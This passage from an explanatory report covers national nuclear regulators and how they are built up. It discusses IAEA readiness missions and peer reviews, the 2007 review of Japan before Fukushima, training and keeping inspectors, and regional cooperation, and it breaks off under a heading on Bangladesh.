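Uzbekistan is a more recent and less clear-cut case. The country decided on nuclear power in 2018 and had a Phase 2 INIR visit in 2021, whose recommendations included stronger regulation. A follow-up team started work on 22 June 2026 (Interfax, 2026). Its review included whether the country was ready on safety and regulation for the next phase, according to Central Asian Light's *IAEA INIR Mission Begins Review of Uzbekistan's Nuclear Infrastructure Development*. Construction began the same month, and IAEA Director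 General Rafael Grossi attended the ceremony, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Uzbekistan may well have fixed most of the problems by then, but it is awkward for the agency to celebrate the start of construction in the same month that its own experts are checking whether the country is ready.

### Ghana before the contract

Ghana addressed regulation early. Its parliament passed a law establishing an independent Nuclear Regulatory Authority in 2015, before the country's first INIR visit in January 2017. Ghana is now in Phase 2.

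Ghana's government has committed $200 million to a 24-month readiness programme and wants a contract for the plant by December 2028, according to Business Day Ghana's *Ghana Commits US$200m to Nuclear Power Ambition, targets EPCF deal by 2028* (2026). Spending starts in January 2027 and the government plans to train more than 2,000 scientists, according to The New Statesman's *Ghana plans US$200 million investment in state-owned nuclear plant* (2026). The 24 months would therefore end in the same month as the contract deadline, so if preparations run late, the government will have to either postpone the contract or sign it before it is ready.

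President John Mahama announced in Moscow on 29 October 2026 that Ghana had opened discussions with Rosatom, a reactor supplier, though there was no contract or price yet, according to The Rio Times' *Ghana Opens Nuclear Plant Talks With Russia* (2026). Early talks do not break the Milestones sequence, and a country can learn a lot from them. But they can also lead it to choose a reactor before its regulator has written the rules that are supposed to inform that choice.

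B&FT's *IEA initiative to assess nuclear power readiness* (2026) reports that the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank in Accra, has begun a one-year study of the institutions, regulation and workforce that Ghana's nuclear power programme needs. If the study finishes on time, the government will have the results about a year before it plans to sign.

### Why governments follow the advice

The IAEA cannot stop a country that skips a step, so any pressure has to come from others.

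Lenders have the most obvious interest in having a competent regulator early, because a reactor earns nothing until it is licensed. The UAE's first unit stood finished for almost two years before it got its license.

The World Bank could become such a lender. It had made only one nuclear loan, to Italy in 1959, and then stayed out of the field for decades. In June 2025 its board agreed to return. The Bank's president, Ajay Banga, told staff that the Bank would work with the IAEA to improve the Bank's advice on safeguards, safety, security and regulation, and later that month he and Grossi signed a partnership agreement. Because the Bank has little nuclear expertise, IAEA standards are the natural ones for it to use when assessing projects.

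The agreement did not require a country to host an INIR visit or reach a milestone before it could borrow. The Bank's first priorities were extending the life of existing reactors, improving grids and speeding up the development of small reactors, and only some of this work concerns newcomers. Tying loans for new plants to an INIR follow-up would give the IAEA's advice much more force.

Even then, a government could borrow elsewhere. Russia lent Bangladesh about 90% of the cost of its first plant, at Rooppur, and Rosatom took on the financing of Akkuyu. Ghana's planned contract also includes finance. When the seller is also the lender, there is no outside bank to ask about the regulator.

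Suppliers have mixed motives for checking whether a customer is ready. The IAEA suggests that they use its guide to judge a customer's progress, and an accident at a customer's plant would hurt their sales everywhere. But they also want the order, and may lose it to a competitor that asks fewer questions. Their governments can be stricter. The UAE's Korean reactors contain American technology, so the sale needed US consent, and the UAE's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States took effect ten days before the order. That agreement was mainly meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but it shows how much a supplier country can ask for when the buyer needs its permission. Some suppliers also train regulators in the countries they sell to.

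Neighbouring countries can object to a new plant and occasionally secure an outside review of it. Belarus built its first plant about 50 km from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, and Lithuania declared it unsafe. Under pressure, Belarus let European regulators review the plant's ability to withstand extreme events. The plant still started up in 2020, and Lithuania then stopped buying electricity from Belarus.

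Reputation is the remaining motive, and it probably explains most INIR visits. A government that wants foreign partners or public trust benefits from being able to say that the IAEA has reviewed its plans. This motive is strongest for governments that care what outsiders think. It also does little to make countries follow the steps in order, because a country gets much of the credit for inviting the team, whether or not it acts on the findings before it starts to build.

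The IAEA notes that two countries that had used the approach started their first reactors between the 2015 and 2024 editions. These must be the UAE and Belarus, since no other newcomer did so in that period. Bangladesh, which had INIR visits in 2011 and 2016 and began construction in 2017, was next. Its Rooppur plant supplied its first electricity on 17 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). Four months earlier, The Daily Star's *Rooppur's next challenge* (2026) had argued that the country's regulatory capacity would be crucial to the plant's long-term safety. Three plants are too few to show whether the approach makes reactors safer, and the countries that used it might have prepared carefully anyway.

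### Small reactors and short timetables

Small modular reactors are making the 10-to-15-year sequence harder to maintain. Companies plan to make much of each reactor in a factory and assemble it on site, so construction should be quicker and the first payment smaller. These reactors also suit small grids such as Norvia's, which could connect a 300-megawatt unit without exceeding 10% of the grid's capacity.

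The IAEA examined these designs in an annex to the 2024 guide and concluded that all 19 issues still apply, although some need less work. A smaller reactor contains less radioactive material, so the emergency zone around it may be smaller, and the operating company may need fewer staff. The agency expects the whole sequence to be shorter but says it has no data yet to confirm this.

The regulator gets little of this relief. It has to cover the same range of subjects as for a large plant, and the IAEA thinks it is unlikely to need fewer staff. It also has less time, because the reactor takes less time to build. Countries in the Model Project took about six years to set up basic regulation of radioactive sources, and the IAEA considers nuclear power significantly more complex. A country that starts with a few hospital inspectors is unlikely to have a reactor regulator in two or three years,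 even if a factory can deliver the reactor by then.

Private developers add to the pressure to move quickly, and in some countries investors rather than the government have started the discussion about nuclear power. The IAEA insists that the government must still lead, because it will be responsible for the waste and any accident long after the investors have been repaid.

Newcomers can save time by accepting part of another country's licensing work. If an experienced regulator has already approved the same design, Norvia's regulator can study that review instead of repeating all the calculations. The IAEA expects this to help with small reactors, as it has with large ones. But the first countries to buy a new design will have few foreign reviews and almost no operating experience to draw on. Norvia's own inspectors will still have to check the concrete on site, and its regulator will still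 have to decide whether the operators are fit to run the plant.

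## Peer reviews of national regulators

The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines national regulators, whether they oversee dozens of reactors or only hospitals and factories. It is separate from INIR missions, which check whether a country is ready for a first reactor. Regulators from other countries compare the host's laws and practices with IAEA safety standards. The agency created the service in 2006 by merging several narrower reviews, and it had carried out 149 missions by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA. The agency's *IRRS Worldwide* lists more than 80 missions by 2016, including follow-ups.

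### From invitation to follow-up

A government normally asks for a review two to three years ahead and agrees on the scope with the IAEA. A full review covers ten subjects, including national law, the regulator's independence and staff, licensing, inspection, enforcement and emergencies. The government may leave out particular agencies or facilities if it gives a reason.

The regulator then assesses itself, which usually takes more than nine months. Its staff answer sets of questions, attach evidence, identify weaknesses and draft a plan to correct them. Two months before the visit, the host sends all this to the reviewers in English. That would be a lot of work for Norvia's regulator, which has six inspectors. The IAEA also offers a narrower advisory mission on radiation safety and security.

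The team usually has 12 to 21 members and stays for 9 to 15 days. The IAEA chooses its members in consultation with the host, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. They read documents, interview officials and watch inspectors work at a plant or hospital. Watching inspections is useful because a regulator can have excellent written procedures that its inspectors do not follow.

The team sorts its findings into three kinds, and the 2007 review of Japan has examples of each:

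- A **recommendation** means the country falls short of an IAEA safety requirement. The standard says that inspection "shall be a continuing activity", so the team recommended giving Japanese inspectors "the authority to carry out inspections at the site at any time".
- A **suggestion** concerns something that would make regulation more effective but is not essential to meet the requirements. The team suggested that Japan's regulator reconsider how often it moved its staff to new jobs.
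- A **good practice** is something other countries could copy. The team praised the regulator for bringing all its nuclear plant inspectors together four times a year to compare findings.

The host country checks the draft report for factual errors, and the IAEA then sends the government a final version. The agency encourages governments to publish the report but cannot require them to. A wealthy host usually covers the review team's travel and living costs, while technical cooperation money can pay for a review in a poorer country.

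If the host then does nothing, the IAEA cannot penalize it. A smaller team should return after two to four years to see what has changed, but the host has to request that visit too. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the follow-up as a requirement of every mission, but in practice nobody can enforce it.

### What hosts do with the findings

The United Kingdom has regulated nuclear power for decades, yet its full review in October 2019 produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. By the follow-up, the British authorities had done enough for the team to close 19 of the recommendations (79%) and ten of the suggestions (53%), according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. The higher closure rate for recommendations fits the greater weight they carry. The team also made six new findings.

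These percentages slightly overstate how much work is finished, because a follow-up team can close a finding if the host has made good progress and the team is confident that the host will finish the rest.

The number of findings is a poor guide to how good a regulator is. The 2010 review of the United States made only two recommendations, along with 20 suggestions and 25 good practices, but it covered only power reactors. The IAEA warns against comparing countries' totals.

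Pakistan had its first review in 2014. Dawn's *Pakistan's nuclear regulatory body effective, says IAEA mission* reports that the follow-up team found new and updated regulations had significantly strengthened nuclear and radiation safety. The remaining work included dismantling old plants, managing spent fuel and disposing of radioactive waste. Pakistan's clearest progress was therefore in its rules, as it was for many countries in the Model Project. The remaining tasks cost more and take decades, so a regulator cannot complete them between two reviews.

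After a full review in China, the team asked for "a comprehensive safety culture oversight programme" and a documented process for planning inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Safety culture means the habits and attitudes that lead staff to put safety first.

The IAEA reports a much higher success rate for its reviews of plant operators. By the follow-up, operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95% of issues, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. This figure includes unfinished work, so it is not directly comparable with the British one. Operators also have an easier task, because a plant manager can change a procedure in a week, while a regulator may need parliament to change a law.

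A finding can help a developing country get assistance, because the IAEA uses the results of peer reviews to decide which technical cooperation activities should come first. If reviewers tell Norvia that its inspectors need training, the regulator has a better case for getting that training. This gives a poor country a reason to be frank with the reviewers, which a rich country that pays for its own training does not have.

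### What the 2007 team told Japan

The Fukushima accident was the hardest test of the peer review method. An IRRS team had reviewed Japan's regulator less than four years before March 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down.

Japan's regulator in 2007 was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The government had set it up in 2001, after an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* describes how the government placed NISA inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote safety guides and checked NISA's licensing work.

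Ten experts from nine countries worked with IAEA staff for six days in June 2007 to review Japan's nuclear regulator. At Japan's request, they looked only at nuclear power plants and left out radiation protection. Their findings are in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007).

The first recommendation was to clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, especially in producing safety guides. The team thought responsibilities among the nuclear bodies seemed "intertwined". It judged NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency, as IAEA standards required, reasoning that the law obliged the minister to put safety first if safety and promotion came into conflict. The team suggested only that the law could make this independence clearer, and did not recommend taking NISA out of the ministry.

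The 2007 IAEA team asked Japan for clearer roles but thought its regulator was already independent. Some later accounts give the team too much credit. *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (The Japan Times, 2011) reported that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007 as in June 2011, when a mission told Japan to preserve both its regulator's independence and the clarity of its role.

On other subjects the team was more perceptive:

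- Japanese law had no rules for accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because officials considered prevention sufficient. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach.
- Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law let them carry out inspections only in set periods. At other times some of their access depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator.
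- Events at foreign plants usually led to no action in Japan unless something similar happened there as well.
- NISA's officials changed jobs every two or three years, which made it hard to build up expertise.

The report would hardly have alarmed a reader in the ministry. The three main findings at the front were all favourable, and the team called the government's practice of continuously improving its safety framework "highly commendable". The report addressed the gap in preparation for severe accidents, the kind that later happened at Fukushima, with a suggestion to continue existing work.

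### The follow-up that Japan postponed

A few weeks after the team left, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, which the reviewers had visited. NISA spent much of the next two years checking how well Japan's plants could withstand earthquakes.

The Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, part of the government's investigation of the Fukushima accident, describes what happened to the follow-up. In August 2009 NISA invited the IAEA to return in February 2010, and the two sides held a preparatory meeting. In November NISA asked to postpone, saying it was reconsidering the whole system of nuclear regulation and expected more earthquake work than planned. It had not issued another invitation by 11 March 2011.

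NISA officials told the investigators that they had wanted to wait until they were confident they could respond to the earlier findings. They expected to settle most of the issues within two or three years. Waiting for that confidence defeats much of the purpose of a follow-up, since a regulator that has made no progress can avoid saying so. Spain, reviewed a year after Japan, had a follow-up scheduled for early 2011.

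A visit in February 2010 probably would not have prevented the accident. None of the 2007 findings on licensing or inspection dealt with tsunamis or a total loss of power. A returning team would probably have asked what NISA had done about severe accidents, and the 13 months before the accident were long enough to buy mobile generators. But NISA would have had to see the need for them and persuade or compel the operators to act.

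Japan's 2007 review did not use the IAEA's standard on emergencies, which reviewers had used in eight other countries, including France, Russia and the United States. After the accident, IAEA experts found that NISA had done little in the response beyond passing orders to the operators, and they wanted it to have a more distinct role. The reviewers might well have noticed this weakness in 2007 if they had covered emergencies.

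### What the reviewers could not see

A commission of Japan's parliament judged NISA much more harshly in 2012. It found that NISA had told operators they need not consider a complete loss of power at a plant, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, NISA ignored several requests for evidence of this, and the commission had to use its legal right to demand it.

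An IRRS team has no such right. It sees what the host provides and talks to the people the host makes available. The IAEA described the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and called it a way for regulators to learn from one another. The 2007 team did visit a plant and meet industry representatives, but a regulator that is too close to its operators is unlikely to say so in its self-assessment. Reviewers can therefore spot a missing regulation much more easily than they can tell that a regulator does what the industry wants.

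The evidence on NISA's independence is mixed. Even after the accident, the government's investigators thought the Nuclear Safety Commission's checks had practically ensured that independence. But they also found that NISA did not control its own personnel policy, and that most of its staff followed the ministry's normal job rotation. An official who expects to return to the department promoting nuclear power has a reason not to annoy it. The 2007 team knew about the rotation but treated it as a question of expertise.

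Published findings had little effect in Japan before the Fukushima accident, although defenders of peer review argue that they put pressure on governments. A Japanese regulator who helped the 2016 review team said that the 2007 team had already raised the problem with inspections but that Japan had never acted on it, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016). The Atomic Energy Society of Japan contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the regulator responded to an incident at the Barsebäck plant by having outsiders examine the agency's ability to review safety, and then took their advice.

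Pressure worked better once Japan had a regulator that wanted to change. The government replaced NISA with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, and an IRRS team reviewed it in January 2016. The 13-day visit covered research reactors, waste, radiation sources and emergencies as well as power plants, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). Philippe Jamet, who had given the closing remarks at the 2007 visit as an IAEA director, led the 2016 team and told reporters that inspectors "should be allowed to go where they want".

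Within about a week of the government receiving the final report, the authority's commissioners decided to give inspectors more freedom, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. Parliament changed the law in 2017. A follow-up team in January 2020 found that Japan had made "considerable headway", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*, and the new inspection system started that April. That was almost 13 years after the 2007 team recommended the change, and more than seven years after Japan replaced the regulator.

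Reviewers also benefit, because they see other ways of doing their job while spending two weeks questioning foreign colleagues. This helps small countries whose staff can join a team, though it doesn't make the host country any safer. The IAEA also uses the findings to revise its standards. It continually has difficulty recruiting enough reviewers.

The scope of reviews may become a bigger issue as countries repeat them. At an IAEA workshop, participants asked for narrower reviews in countries that had already had two full rounds, with subjects chosen by looking for gaps. The agency has already cut the number of self-assessment questions by 75%. Narrower reviews would save a lot of work, but the host should not be the only one deciding where the gaps are, because a regulator like NISA might not have chosen to have its relations with the industry reviewed.

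### Compulsory reviews in the European Union

Peer review is mandatory in the European Union under a 2009 Euratom directive, which governments strengthened in 2014 after Fukushima. At least once every ten years, each member state must assess its nuclear safety framework and regulator, invite an international peer review, and report the outcome to the European Commission and the other member states. Most governments use an IRRS mission to meet this requirement. A 2011 directive has a similar rule for radioactive waste, and the IAEA has prepared guidance on holding the two kinds of review back to back.

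The Commission can take a government to court for failing to arrange a review, but not for ignoring a recommendation, unless the problem the reviewers found also breaks EU law. Governments must therefore submit to review by foreign regulators, but they mostly decide how to respond.

The directive would not have helped much in Japan, because a country reviewed in 2007 would not have needed another review until 2017, six years after the accident. It also asks for a review of "relevant segments" of the national system, so a government still has some say over what the team examines. A rule aimed at Japan's failure would have set a date for the follow-up, whether or not the regulator felt ready, and required the government to publish what it had done about each finding.

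The 2014 changes also introduced another kind of review, which gives governments less choice. At least every six years, member states examine the same technical subject at their nuclear installations and review one another's results. The first round began in 2017 and covered the ageing of reactors, and the second covered fire protection. These reviews focus on the plants, so they do not replace reviews of the regulator. But every country with relevant installations has to answer questions on the subject at the same time, so a regulator that is behind on fire protection cannot delay the discussion until it has caught up.

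## Training regulators, keeping them and sharing them across regions

Peer reviewers can tell a country that it needs more trained inspectors, but the country has to recruit, train and keep them. The IAEA can help a great deal with training but has little say over who stays, because governments set the salaries. Small countries can share some of the work with their neighbours, which reduces the number of specialists each needs.

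### From a short course to six months of study

The technical cooperation programme trains people in three main ways. The numbers come from the IAEA and cover every field, from crop breeding to radiation safety:

| Type of training | What it involves | People in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training course | Group teaching, usually for a week or more | 3,710, on 180 courses |
| Fellowship | Practical work or study at a foreign institute, most often for one to three months | 1,098 |
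| Scientific visit | A short trip by a senior specialist to see how others work | 685 |

A new inspector might start with a course like the one for new regulators in Accra, which ran from May to July 2024. Other courses are shorter and narrower, such as the IAEA's July 2024 workshop in Montevideo, held in Spanish, on licensing and inspecting radioactive sources. A month later the IAEA invited Caribbean officials to Vienna to discuss how to organise and staff an independent regulator. That summer it also opened a school for officials who write national policies on radiation safety, and it has since held sessions for African countries in English and French.

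The most thorough training is a six-month postgraduate course in radiation protection. Its syllabus includes radiation measurement, the biological effects of radiation, regulation, medical and industrial uses, and emergencies (Luciani, 2025). Participants also complete a project and learn how to teach. Luciani lists ten centres in Africa, Europe and Asia that teach the course in English, French, Arabic or Russian. The IAEA reports that Malaysia's 2024 course produced 25 graduates. The Caribbean now has a course too. Its first class had 12 people from six countries, according to the University of the West Indies at Mona.

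Close to 2,500 people from 137 countries had taken the course by 2025, according to the IAEA's *Preparing Tomorrow's Radiation Protection Professionals*. That total took almost 45 years to reach and averages about 18 graduates per country, or one every two and a half years. Some of them work for hospitals or companies instead of the regulator.

The IAEA therefore also trains people to teach others. It held a five-day course in Athens for radiation protection officers, who look after safety inside a hospital or company. The officers prepared practical exercises for training programmes in their own countries. One good teacher can reach dozens of colleagues in their own language, for much less than it costs to send them abroad. But the national programme may stop if that teacher leaves.

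### How much of the training reaches regulators

The yearly figures do not show how many trainees work for regulators, and the nearest substitute is spending by field. The IAEA reports that safety and security received €20.6 million in 2024, or 15% of the programme's €137.3 million. If trainees were split across fields in the same proportions as spending, about 820 of that year's 5,493 trainees were in safety and security.

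That heading is only a rough proxy for work on regulation, but several hundred regulators trained a year is a reasonable guess. If that is right, most of the training goes to people who use the technology.

Safety and security accounted for 27% of spending in Europe, 19% in Latin America, 18% in Asia and the Pacific, and only 8% in Africa. Large equipment purchases for Malawi and Kenya lowered Africa's percentage in 2024, but without those two countries' national projects it would still have been at most about 10%. Africa received €3.5 million for safety and security, roughly €75,000 per country. It also had the weakest results in the Model Project's 2004 count.

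The programme spent €62.6 million that year on experts, training and meetings, or about €4,300 for each trainee, expert, lecturer and meeting participant. This average includes both people who attended a meeting for a few days and people who studied for a year, so it is not the cost of a fellowship. Still, it suggests that training an inspector is fairly cheap compared with buying a radiotherapy machine.

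### Why inspectors leave

High turnover had already held back the Model Project, according to Mrabit and colleagues. Most small regulators belong to the civil service, where pay depends on grade and length of service. A hospital or mining company can pay a radiation specialist much more. Training widens this pay gap, because an inspector who returns from six months of study has a qualification that other employers want.

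Foreign employers compete for trained regulators, as the United Arab Emirates did when it staffed its nuclear regulator. A small office also offers few promotions. A regulator with ten staff may have one director and two section heads, so an ambitious inspector could wait a decade for one of those jobs.

Losing an inspector can hurt the regulator more than the country. An inspector who becomes a hospital's radiation protection officer still protects patients, whereas one who emigrates takes the skill abroad. But inspectors who hope to work for a hospital have a reason to inspect it leniently.

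Suppose the invented country Norvia has expanded its regulator to ten posts. It takes six months to fill a vacancy and two years to train a recruit to inspect alone, and only fully trained people leave. Each departure then costs the regulator two and a half years of a trained inspector's work. Over the long run, the ten posts look like this:

| Departures a year | Vacant posts | People in training | Fully trained inspectors |
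|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

If two people leave each year (20% turnover), only half the posts hold someone who can inspect a radiotherapy clinic alone. Those five people also have to teach the four trainees. Norvia would lose five inspectors in the time an average country gains one graduate of the postgraduate course.

### Who stayed after a fellowship

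The IAEA has occasionally tried to find out what happened to its former fellows. The first survey, in the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Fellows*, covered people who trained in 2001 and 2002, and a later one covered fellows from 2005 to 2008. In 2017 the agency wrote to those who trained between 2009 and 2014.

Of the former fellows who replied to the IAEA, 99% went straight back to their home institute and 64% stayed there for more than four years. When they replied, 91% still lived in the country they had applied from, and 89% still worked in the field they had trained in.

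The 64% figure understates how long these people stayed, because about a third of the fellowships began in 2013 or 2014 and most of those fellows could not have been back for more than four years when the survey was done.

The larger problem is that only 1,848 of the 6,435 fellows (29%) replied. The agency contacted them by email, and people who have changed jobs or emigrated are harder to reach and probably less inclined to answer. Respondents who said they still lived in their home country make up only about 26% of all the fellows. The true share is surely much higher, but the survey cannot show by how much.

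The results also do not separate regulators from doctors or crop scientists. An agronomist at a state research station may have few other possible employers, while a radiation inspector has several. The IAEA also selects people who are likely to stay. According to an older IAEA account, it never gave fellowships to people who had no job or were not working on a specific national project. The survey is therefore decent evidence that fellowships do not usually lead to emigration, but little evidence of whether regulators keep their inspectors.

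### Ways to keep them

A government can make training conditional on a promise to stay, known as a service bond. According to the same IAEA account, fellows agreed to work on their project at home for at least two years. Under the agency's guide for applicants, fellows still agree to return to their home institute.

A bond costs almost nothing and protects the regulator from losing someone in the month after an expensive course. But the IAEA cannot easily enforce it against a fellow who has moved abroad. A national employer can demand repayment, though a rich hospital hiring the person may pay the bill. Norvia needs about two years to train an inspector, so a two-year bond that starts on the first day of work runs out just as the person becomes useful. A bond makes more sense after a long course for someone who already knows the job.

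Higher pay deals with the cause more directly, and it is often cheaper than it looks. If a raise cut Norvia's departures from two a year to one, its ten posts would yield 7.5 trained inspectors. At the old pay, with a fifth of the staff leaving every year, Norvia would need 15 posts to get the same number. Any raise below 50% would therefore cost less than hiring five extra people, even before the savings on training.

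A separate pay scale for radiation inspectors is politically difficult because food and mining inspectors will want one too, and the finance ministry expects this. Some governments avoid the problem by moving the regulator out of the civil service. Britain made its nuclear regulator a public corporation in 2014, which gave it more freedom over staffing and pay.

Licence fees can pay for part of the raise. The British regulator recovers most of its costs from the companies it oversees, but those are large nuclear companies. If Norvia licensed 150 clinics and firms at €300 a year each, it would collect €45,000, less than a third of the salary bill for ten people earning €15,000. Many of those clinics are public, so their fees would only move money between ministries. Fees also help only if the law lets the regulator keep them instead of sending them to the treasury.

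Training more people than the regulator needs is the simplest remedy, and a donor can pay for most of it. It keeps a small office from collapsing when two people resign in the same month, and the extra specialists end up in hospitals that need them. But it doesn't slow departures, so with 20% turnover, a larger regulator will still have only half its posts filled by trained inspectors.

Norvia would probably do best with a modest separate pay scale, supported by fees, and a bond for anyone it sends on a long course. Outsiders can pay for the course, but only the government can keep the job attractive in the long term. If a donor topped up salaries for a few years, the inspectors would have a strong reason to leave when the project ended.

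### The regional agreements

Countries can also reduce the number of specialists they need by sharing them. Three agreements between governments organise much of this work:

- **RCA**, for Asia and the Pacific, dates from 1972 and has 22 member governments, according to the IAEA.
- **ARCAL**, for Latin America and the Caribbean, began in 1984.
- **AFRA**, for Africa, began in 1990.

Arab states in Asia have a fourth regional agreement, called ARASIA. The national representatives of all four agreements planned to meet around the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026, according to the IAEA.

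Under each agreement, every government appoints a representative, and the representatives meet to set priorities and choose projects. The RCA Regional Office announced the 47th meeting of RCA representatives for May 2026 in Mumbai. In ARCAL, one board decides policy and another, made up of national coordinators, handles the technical side. AFRA similarly has a yearly meeting of representatives and a technical working group. A country with experience in a subject often leads the projects on it.

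None of the three agreements has much money of its own. The IAEA pays for most projects through the Technical Cooperation Fund and does much of the administration. South Korea hosts and supports the RCA's office in Daejeon, AFRA asks its members for voluntary payments to a separate fund, and members of all three lend experts, classrooms and laboratories. Gifts paid for 29% of regional projects in Latin America in 2024, compared with 8% in Africa and 9% in Asia and the Pacific, according to the IAEA. These percentages include regional projects outside the agreements.

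### What a shared centre does

A regional designated centre is an existing institute that agrees to serve neighbouring countries as well as its own. Some centres teach, while others do measurement or testing.

Ghana is a good example from Africa. Its Atomic Energy Commission hosts the English-language postgraduate course in radiation protection, and the graduate school it runs with the University of Ghana is an AFRA-designated regional centre for nuclear education. The IAEA reports that in 2024 Ghana received 62 foreign fellows and scientific visitors and hosted two courses for 67 people from abroad. A country that needs one new graduate every year or two cannot justify running its own six-month course, but its inspector can train in Ghana and see how another African country regulates hospitals on a limited budget.

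Calibration is even better suited to sharing. An inspector's radiation meter drifts with age, so a laboratory has to check it regularly against a known dose. This requires a shielded room, a strong radiation source and a reference instrument that a more precise laboratory has checked. Argentina, Brazil and Cuba have such laboratories. A small ARCAL member with eight meters would need one for perhaps two days a year, so it can send the meters to a neighbour instead. If a meter shows 90 when the true value is 100, the laboratory issues a certificate with a correction factor of 1.11, and the inspector multiplies the meter's readings by that number. The meters may spend weeks in customs on the way back, so the regulator needs spares.

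Dose measurement can also be done by post. An RCA member as small as Palau might have a few dozen people who work with radiation. Each wears a badge containing a crystal that stores some of the energy it absorbs. Every month or two the hospital posts the badges to a larger country, where a laboratory heats the crystals and works out the dose from the light they give off. If one nurse's reading is ten times the usual level, the laboratory can report it within days. But someone in the smaller country then has to visit the hospital, find out why, and stop the work if necessary.

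Cancer hospitals have a similar system. By mid-2025 the IAEA had designated 12 Anchor Centres to support cancer care in neighbouring countries. The centres mainly help users of the technology, so the people who inspect those users still need their own training.

### Networks that regulators run themselves

AFRA, ARCAL and the RCA promote nuclear science in general, and their government representatives often come from bodies that use or promote it. The RCA Regional Office recently announced new representatives from Indonesia's national research agency and Nepal's science ministry. This suits an agreement about research and training, but an inspector may not want to discuss a difficult enforcement case in front of them.

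Regulators have therefore formed their own networks. African regulators founded the Forum of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies in Africa in 2009. The Ibero-American FORO, founded in 1997, brings together regulators from Latin America and Spain. Members compare rules, discuss accidents and work on common problems. FORO developed a method and software for finding the steps in radiotherapy where a mistake is most likely to harm a patient. A regulator with six inspectors can now use tools in its own language that it could not have developed alone.

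The IAEA supports a similar group, the Regulatory Cooperation Forum, through which experienced regulators help newer ones. In June 2025 the IAEA brought the forum's members to Vienna to review progress in the countries receiving this help.

These networks also have a weakness, because a regulator needs some spare staff to take part, and those with the fewest inspectors have the most to learn. A forum can lend them an expert or share a procedure, but it cannot force a government to fill empty posts.

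### Unpaid shares and uneven benefits

Many of the countries that use regional projects pay nothing into the fund that finances them. Twenty-four African members paid nothing for 2024, although ten of them had pledged at least their full share. The shares of all 24 came to about €126,000, or 1% of what the IAEA spent on regional projects in Africa that year, so full payment would show commitment without changing the budget much.

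The benefits are also uneven. When the IAEA divided its 2024 regional spending among the participating countries, Morocco's share was €761,000 and the Gambia's €42,000, while Brazil's was €608,000 and Haiti's €54,000. A country with many nuclear specialists has more people to send on courses and more projects worth joining. But a small country can still receive a large share, as Palau did with €421,000.

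Host countries also gain, because their teachers and laboratories get regular work. Morocco, South Africa and Ghana together received 57% of the fellows and scientific visitors who trained in Africa. Designated centres are meant to concentrate training in a few countries. A fair scheme would reserve places for the smallest regulators and perhaps pay for someone to cover for staff who are away training. Otherwise an office with two inspectors has to choose between training one of them and carrying out its inspections.

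### What neighbours cannot share

Countries can pool laboratories, courses and reviewers because these provide knowledge, which applies in any country, but licences, inspections and penalties depend on legal power. A Ghanaian inspector can accompany a Liberian colleague to a hospital in Monrovia and point out a missing shield, but only an official with authority under Liberian law can order the hospital to stop using the machine. Similarly, a foreign laboratory can show that a worker's dose was too high but cannot fine the employer.

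Every country therefore needs at least a few inspectors of its own, even if its neighbours have good ones. If countries share calibration rooms and textbooks, those inspectors can concentrate on inspections.

Governments could go further and share a regulator. Six Eastern Caribbean states already do this for civil aviation, and their parliaments have given the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority legal powers in each country. A joint radiation regulator for small islands could work the same way and offer its staff more chances of promotion. But governments have a stronger reason to agree on aviation, because airlines need recognised safety oversight to fly abroad, while hospitals use their X-ray machines only at home.

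## Reactor vendors that train their customers' regulators

A government buying its first nuclear power plant often learns regulation from the seller's country, because the regulators who know the design best usually work there. It may even take that country's advice on whether to license the plant. Neighbouring countries can share a calibration laboratory, but they can seldom explain a reactor that none of them has licensed.

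In Russia, the state company Rosatom builds and exports reactors, and a separate agency, Rostechnadzor, regulates them. Rosatom trains the people who will run a plant abroad. Rostechnadzor and VO Safety, a company that gives the agency technical support, train and advise the people who will inspect the plant. But all three belong to the Russian state, which often finances the sale as well.

### Why buyers turn to the seller

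A country's first nuclear plant usually copies an existing plant of the same design, called the "reference plant". Rooppur, the first plant in Bangladesh, copies Novovoronezh in Russia. Rostechnadzor, the Russian regulator, licensed Novovoronezh, so its experts have already worked through the safety analysis and seen how the reactor behaves. Norvia's inspectors would have to start from thousands of pages written to Russian codes.

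Much of the other help comes with the reactor sale. Bangladesh has 28 years to repay Russia's loan for the $12.65 billion Rooppur plant, at an interest rate capped at 4%, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bangladesh*. The contract lists the Russian codes that the design may follow. Atom Media's *Pre-licensing training of the personnel for operation of Rooppur NPP* (2024) reports that Rosatom's academy prepared 48 of the plant's specialists for their licensing examination. A regulator from a third country would have to learn the design before it could help, and someone would have to pay for that.

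### Bangladesh and Rostechnadzor

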